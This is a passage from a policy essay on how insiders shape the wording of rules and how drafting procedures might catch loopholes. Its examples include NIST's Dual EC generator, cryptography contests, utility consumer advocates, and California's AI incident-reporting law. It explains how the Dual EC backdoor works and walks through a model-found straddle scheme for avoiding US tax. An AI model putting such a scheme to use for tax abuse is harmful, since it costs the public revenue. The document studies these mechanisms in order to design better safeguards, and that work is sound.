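Good evidence shows that legislators with few staff borrow the most text, and that firms that assess themselves skew the results in their own favor. These findings don't establish that borrowed text creates gaps that favor the companies, because the legislators who pass model bills and the regulators who let banks use their own models are different people working on different laws. Borrowed wording could turn out to have no more gaps than average, perhaps because the companies' lawyers draft more carefully than a part-time legislator with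 one assistant.

Testing that step would require comparing clauses written by insiders with similar clauses written by other people, and identifying gaps without relying on complaints. Liu, Mou and colleagues have partly met the second requirement by using a language model to rediscover loopholes that had already been patched. Researchers could try the same procedure on clauses that nobody has challenged, which would remove much of the selection problem.

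Researchers still need to know who wrote each clause. State bills copied from known model bills could provide some of that information now, because a researcher could run the search on copied bills and on original bills about the same subject, then compare the number of gaps and whom they favour. For federal rules, the contacts that Wagner and her colleagues counted show who talked to the agency but seldom which words resulted. For the European AI standards, the drafting records are closed.

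## Drafting procedures that have been tried

Researchers have not measured how many gaps insiders add to technical rules, but officials have tried several ways to catch them. The best documented reform followed a failure in cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, had let an agency with more expertise supply part of a standard.

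### Contests in which rivals attack

Encryption relies on keys that nobody can guess. Computers make them with a random number generator, which stretches a short unpredictable seed into a long string of bits that look random. In the mid-2000s NIST published a standard with four generators. Two came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and also breaks foreign codes. One of the NSA's generators, Dual EC, had a possible back door.

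Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the result, then multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number.

If the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they can take the output, which is most of *s*Q, guess the missing bits and multiply by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, the result reveals the next secret number and everything the generator produces afterwards. Whoever chose the points could have ruled this out by using a method that proves nobody knows *d*.

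Cryptographers raised the possible back door while NIST was still drafting. They also noticed that the output was slightly biased because the generator held back too few bits. Holding back more bits would have removed the bias and left an attacker with too many combinations to try. Cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2014) cites two public studies from early 2006 that had already shown the generator to be defective.

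NIST responded by adding a method for making new points, but it recommended the original points and required them in any product that sought its validation. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reports that NIST did this because the Defense Department was already using Dual EC and NIST thought a back door unlikely. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

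The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so it fits the definition of an insider drafter. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted and used the back door in Dual EC. NIST told everyone to stop using Dual EC, which by then was in more than 50 NIST-validated products.

The reviewers encouraged NIST to hold open competitions where appropriate. NIST had already run one to choose AES, the cipher that now protects most web traffic, and it ran another for encryption that could resist attacks by quantum computers. Breaking an entry had to take at least as much computing as searching for a 128-bit AES key. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein 2023) counts 69 complete entries in 2017, 20 of which researchers broke during the first round.

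Later rounds eliminated more candidates. In 2022, NIST's *Third Round Status Report* sent a scheme called SIKE to a fourth round, and researchers broke it within weeks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack took an hour on a laptop.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported its own attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme in a newer NIST contest that had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, working under a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

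Contests work well in cryptography because rivals gain when a competitor's entry fails, anyone can check an attack, and nobody is yet relying on the losing design. However, Bernstein found high failure rates even among the entries NIST picked for the second round, and he knows of no study that measures whether contests reduce failures compared with other ways of choosing. A contest does give officials alternatives when an entry fails, but alternatives don't help if officials defer to the agency that supplied the weak design. NIST had three other generators in 2006 and kept Dual EC anyway.

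For an AI law, the entries could be rival definitions of a reportable incident, and the attacks could be events that a definition misses. Legislators would first have to publish a list of events that any definition must cover, as NIST published its minimum level of security. This may be hard, because they may disagree about which events belong on the list. The state would also have to pay outsiders to look for gaps, because large AI developers may all benefit from a narrow definition, as almost every member of the tobacco committee benefited from low tar readings.

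### A paid advocate for the public

Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have set up public offices to argue for consumers when utility companies ask to raise their prices. Legislators had worried that the utilities were capturing the state commissions that regulate them. An advocate has a right to see everything a utility files, bring evidence and expert witnesses, and appeal to the courts, but doesn't make decisions. In 2009, the average office had a budget of $1 million to $2 million and 10 to 15 staff.

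*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covers all 1,349 major reviews of electricity prices between 1980 and 2007. The analysis followed states over time and adjusted for lasting differences between them, since states that create consumer advocates may differ from others in other ways. In states with advocates, commissions allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money 0.45 percentage points lower, which cut the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Utilities in those states also asked for fewer price reviews.

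A case from Illinois shows how an advocate can have this effect. In 2006 the electricity company Commonwealth Edison asked the state utility commission for a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who valued the company by a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%. The commission didn't adopt the Board's figure, but the Board had given it evidence for going below its staff's recommendation.

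Most of the $7.9 million is a transfer from shareholders to customers rather than a gain to society. The result is also about prices, and nobody has tested whether advocates prevent loopholes. But utilities, like AI developers, know more about their costs than the regulator does, and the advocate's main tool is the right to see what the company filed.

Advocates also have interests of their own. Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates tilted prices in favour of households over businesses, although most have a mandate to represent every customer. Holburn, in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create advocates when they were less sure of re-election, apparently to protect their supporters after they lost power. These interests are a good reason to publish an advocate's arguments and let others reply, as happens in price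 reviews, but not a strong reason to do without an advocate, because the companies at the same hearing have interests too.

Wei and colleagues suggest public advocates as one remedy for capture in AI policy. Money would not be the main obstacle. If the five developers that California's law mainly covers split the cost of a $2 million office equally, each would pay $400,000, less than 0.1% of the law's $500 million revenue threshold. An office staffed with AI engineers would cost more than one staffed with accountants, but the cost would still be small for these companies. *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* describes a similar levy, which the province's energy regulator uses to reimburse outside groups for the cost of taking part in hearings.

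A commission has to justify its decision from the evidence, or a court may overturn it, whereas legislators can ignore an advocate without giving a reason. An AI advocate would therefore have the most influence over agencies' rules and how companies interpret their own safety frameworks, and the least over the wording of a statute.

### Government's own experts

In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, NIST's own account of what went wrong, Kelsey (2015) says that the agency relied on the NSA for elliptic-curve expertise that it lacked. NIST's cryptographers concentrated on the kinds of generator they knew best, so the NSA's contribution received the least scrutiny. A regulator therefore needs experts who understand the clauses an insider supplies, which may not be the ones its staff know best.

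The Visiting Committee wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be able to reject the NSA's advice, but did not tell it to stop asking for that advice. This approach keeps the insiders and adds people who can check their work, which answers the objection critics often raise that restricting insiders would deprive lawmakers of expertise.

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one, part of NIST, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They have mainly tested models, largely by agreement with the companies that build them. They do not write statutes, but their engineers could read a draft definition and list the events it would miss. An institute that depends on companies for access to models may hesitate to criticise the companies' wording, so it would need a legal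 right to that access.

A drafting body would also need rules about its staff, because AI labs hire from the same pool of people. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, had worked at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Wei and colleagues recommend conflict-of-interest reviews, ethics officers with training in AI, and better pay and careers for regulators. Birhane and colleagues, drawing on campaigns against the tobacco industry, favour a stricter approach, with binding rules on contact between government and companies.

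A long ban on moving between the labs and an institute that drafts AI rules would keep out many of the people the institute needs, since they learned the subject at the labs. A narrower rule would exclude fewer of them. For example, it could let an engineer who has just left a lab comment on the record about a scope definition, but not draft it if it decides whether the former employer's models are covered. It could also bar staff who leave for a lab from lobbying the institute for a year or two. These restrictions would not remove sincere sympathy for former colleagues, so the institute should also publish its advice.

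### A record of who proposed which words

Readers of the random number standard could not easily tell that the NSA had helped write it, because NIST had thanked the agency in the acknowledgements instead of naming it as an author. When NIST tried to reconstruct what had happened, staff struggled to find old drafts, meeting minutes and internal analyses because each author had kept records in their own way.

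Under the changes listed in Kelsey's presentation, NIST would name every co-author, identify any contribution from the NSA, and require public analysis before adopting an algorithm the NSA had designed. It would publish comments on drafts and answer each one publicly. It also planned to keep intermediate drafts and accept comments at any time, since researchers often find flaws after the official comment period closes. NIST's published account of its process went through two rounds of public comment and provides for a review every five years.

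A record of this kind takes little effort to keep, and readers could have used one to see, for example, who asked legislators to narrow California's incident definition. But a record only helps readers know where to look. NIST kept the Dual EC generator even though its flaws were public, and in the coin-jar experiment people guessed worse when they were warned about an adviser's interest. Kelsey himself thought the process changes "might help" but were mostly not enough, and put more weight on independent expertise and a different culture at NIST.

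Even after the reforms, outsiders did not get a full record. Bernstein writes that NIST released only a little about how it chose the second-round entries, and that more came out through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

The main objection is the need for secrecy. Some people give useful comments only in private or under a nondisclosure agreement, and Kelsey said that NIST was still working out how to handle these. The NSA's prepublication review had sometimes delayed the naming of its contributors. Some attacks also need to stay secret for a while. In December 2026, American officials said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). Publishing those details immediately could help attackers.

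Secrecy is harder to justify for a draft law. Nobody can exploit a gap in a bill until it takes effect, so the safest time to publish the gap is before the vote. A company may still need to protect trade secrets in its evidence, but the wording it proposes for the statute cannot be one, because the statute will be public.

### Negotiating the draft

In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings together the people a rule will affect before it writes a proposal. They trade concessions until they reach a draft they can all accept, and the agency then usually publishes it for comment. Congress endorsed the method in 1990 and reauthorised it permanently in 1996. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

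Coglianese (1997) tested the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits in *Assessing Consensus*. Of the 12 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated and adopted, six ended up in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. With so few rules, the higher rate could be due to chance. If a quarter of all rules normally attracted a lawsuit, six or more out of 12 would do so about one time in 18. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but weaker evidence that it causes them. Coglianese thought negotiation could cause lawsuits because it creates new things to disagree about. The practitioner Philip Harter disputed his findings, and Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that the promised benefits "remain unfulfilled". The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*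 also reports doubts about whether the method saves time.

Lawsuits are a poor measure of loopholes, because if all the negotiators benefit from a loophole, none of them will sue over it. But negotiation could bring in public interest groups while staff were still choosing the definitions. Those groups were almost absent from that stage of the toxic air rules.

Groups' ability to influence negotiations over AI rules would depend on their funding and how many of them took part. The process would need to pay for groups that can't afford months of meetings, include those an incident could harm, such as Hugging Face, and publish what each side gave up. The EU's code of practice left the final wording to independent chairs, so the participants didn't all have to agree, which probably made it quicker to finish.

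### Searching a draft for loopholes

A legislature can also hire people to attack a bill as a hostile lawyer would, much as tax professors did with the 2017 American tax legislation. The work is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models for some of it. Tax law suits these experiments because it is mostly written text and the money at stake is easy to count.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 real schemes for reducing American taxes. They gave models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a working scheme. A tax lawyer graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 schemes that worked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven.

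One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of a fund that holds a straddle with a $100 gain on one side and a $100 loss on the other. The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer gets $90 of the tax loss. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. The fund sells the winning side later in the same year, and the taxpayer owes tax on only $10 of the gain. The taxpayer has a net deduction of $80 without having lost $80. Congress had restricted straddles, but selling both sides within one year avoids the restriction.

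The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The team altered each of the 36 schemes so that it could not work, then asked the models whether it was at least arguable. OpenAI's o3 wrongly accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. An agency that used these models would have had to check many false alarms, and checking is the expensive part. Each scheme in the collection took at least nine hours of work by experts, many of whom charge more than $1,000 an hour.

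Other studies from that period also found that models needed help. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that even the best model fell far short of exploiting every loophole available to it. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the tax code with only one of three prompting methods. It proposes having a model translate the statute into formal rules and a conventional logic program check them, since the program gives the same answer every time.

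*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) used formal rules to search for loopholes. Simulated taxpayers tried sequences of transactions under the rules, and the system flagged the profitable ones. It found a real type of tax loophole, and the researchers thought that with enough computing power a public body could check every new law this way. The main obstacle was translating legal text into code accurately.

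Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the success rates are probably too low for current systems. The attack on HAWK and the newer experiment by Liu, Mou and colleagues on patched loopholes both suggest this. Checking has not become easier at the same rate. Anthropic's model took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Researchers can run an attack to see whether it recovers the key, but law has no equivalent test, because only a court can settle what a disputed phrase means.

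An AI bill would be easier to check for gaps than the tax code. California's incident definition is a few lines long, and a model could test it against a list of events. It seems sensible for legislators to use models from several developers, including one whose weights they can run themselves, because the companies that a bill regulates also make most of the leading models. There is no evidence that a model would hide a gap that benefits its maker, but using several models is an easy way to reduce the risk. Legislators should also have a person confirm each reported gap before amending the bill.

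Firms can run the same search after a law passes, which is partly why Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 schemes. They shared all 36 with researchers at the tax authority. If a legislature does not search its draft, the companies' lawyers will be the first to search it.

### Fixed criteria and the power to change them

Fixed criteria limit self-assessment, as in the repair of the power grid's cybersecurity standards. Their value depends on where the drafters set the threshold, and even a precise threshold can be hard to apply. NIST's minimum for quantum-resistant encryption was about as clear as a criterion can be. But the designers of one winning scheme, Kyber, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take 2^151 steps, against a minimum of 2^143, and admitted that the true figure could be 2^16 times higher or lower, so the version might have met the minimum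 easily or missed it. In December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's latest research and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards.

An anti-evasion clause forbids arrangements whose purpose is to get around a rule. It helps when someone has reorganised to exploit a gap, but only if an official uses it. The CFTC had such a clause when banks removed guarantees from their foreign swaps, but did not use it. Firms can also fairly object that they cannot tell in advance which arrangements such a clause forbids.

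The American tax authority publishes a list of transactions that it regards as abusive, and taxpayers who use one of them, or something substantially similar, must report it. The list lets officials respond to schemes that the drafters of the tax code never imagined, and it warns taxpayers. Of the 36 schemes that Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected, 29 came from this list, so it is a good record of the gaps people have used. The descriptions leave out the details that someone would need to copy a scheme.

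A similar list for AI could name kinds of incident that developers must report, and an agency could add new kinds as they appeared. This power needs limits, because officials who can change a definition can also weaken it, as the CFTC weakened its rule on collateral. Legislators could let the agency add incidents but not remove them, and require a public notice period before each addition. Companies would face some uncertainty about future duties, but reporting another kind of incident costs much less than redesigning a product.

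### Testing the procedures on California's incident definition

SB 53's reporting duty does not cover losses of control or thefts of model weights that injure nobody, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The table gives a judgement of how each drafting procedure would probably have handled this gap.

| Procedure | Found the gap before the vote? | Closed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open attack on the final text | Yes | Only if legislators had already agreed which events to cover |
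| Funded public advocate | Yes | Possibly, by proposing other wording |
| Government's own experts | Yes | Possibly, by correcting the advice to legislators |
| Record of who proposed the words | No | Unlikely |
| Negotiated draft | Possibly | Unlikely, since similar talks produced the change |
| Loophole search by a model or a lawyer | Yes | Not by itself |
| Anti-evasion clause | No | No, since OpenAI did not evade anything |
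| Power to add kinds of incident | No | Yes, after the first incident |

A critic could easily have found this gap by asking whether the text covered a stolen model that nobody had misused yet, or a model that broke into another company's computers. But staff had already warned legislators about the harm requirement, and legislators accepted it to satisfy opponents, so a procedure that only finds gaps would have added little.

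A search might still have helped. An engineer or advocate who compared the text with New York's could have corrected the staff's advice that the two were similar, and the sponsor would have had an alternative ready to offer. A search might also have drawn attention to the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the staff's general warning about harm did not address.

An advocate would have had the best chance of changing the outcome before the vote, though not a very good one. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 and took part in the late discussions, and legislators narrowed the definition anyway. A public office would have had more staff and a right to see companies' proposals, but it would still have faced a legislature that needed the Governor's signature a year after he had vetoed a stronger bill.

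Some of these procedures are too slow for last-minute amendments, but others are quick. Legislators voted on SB 53 only a week after amending the definition, which was too little time for a NIST contest. Those contests can take years, and even one round of the signature contest that included HAWK took 18 months, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. But a model or a lawyer could have tested a few lines of text in a day, and naming the source of each amendment would have taken minutes. Requiring such a check before any scope definition or reporting trigger changes in the final days would delay a bill very little.

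A power to add incidents to the definition would have helped most after the Hugging Face attack. The emergency office could soon have proposed adding break-ins at other companies, perhaps with OpenAI's suggested wording as one option. Instead, the change has to wait for a new statute. Legislators could easily have added this definition to the three that the state's technology department must review every year, but the department would also have needed the power to act on its review.
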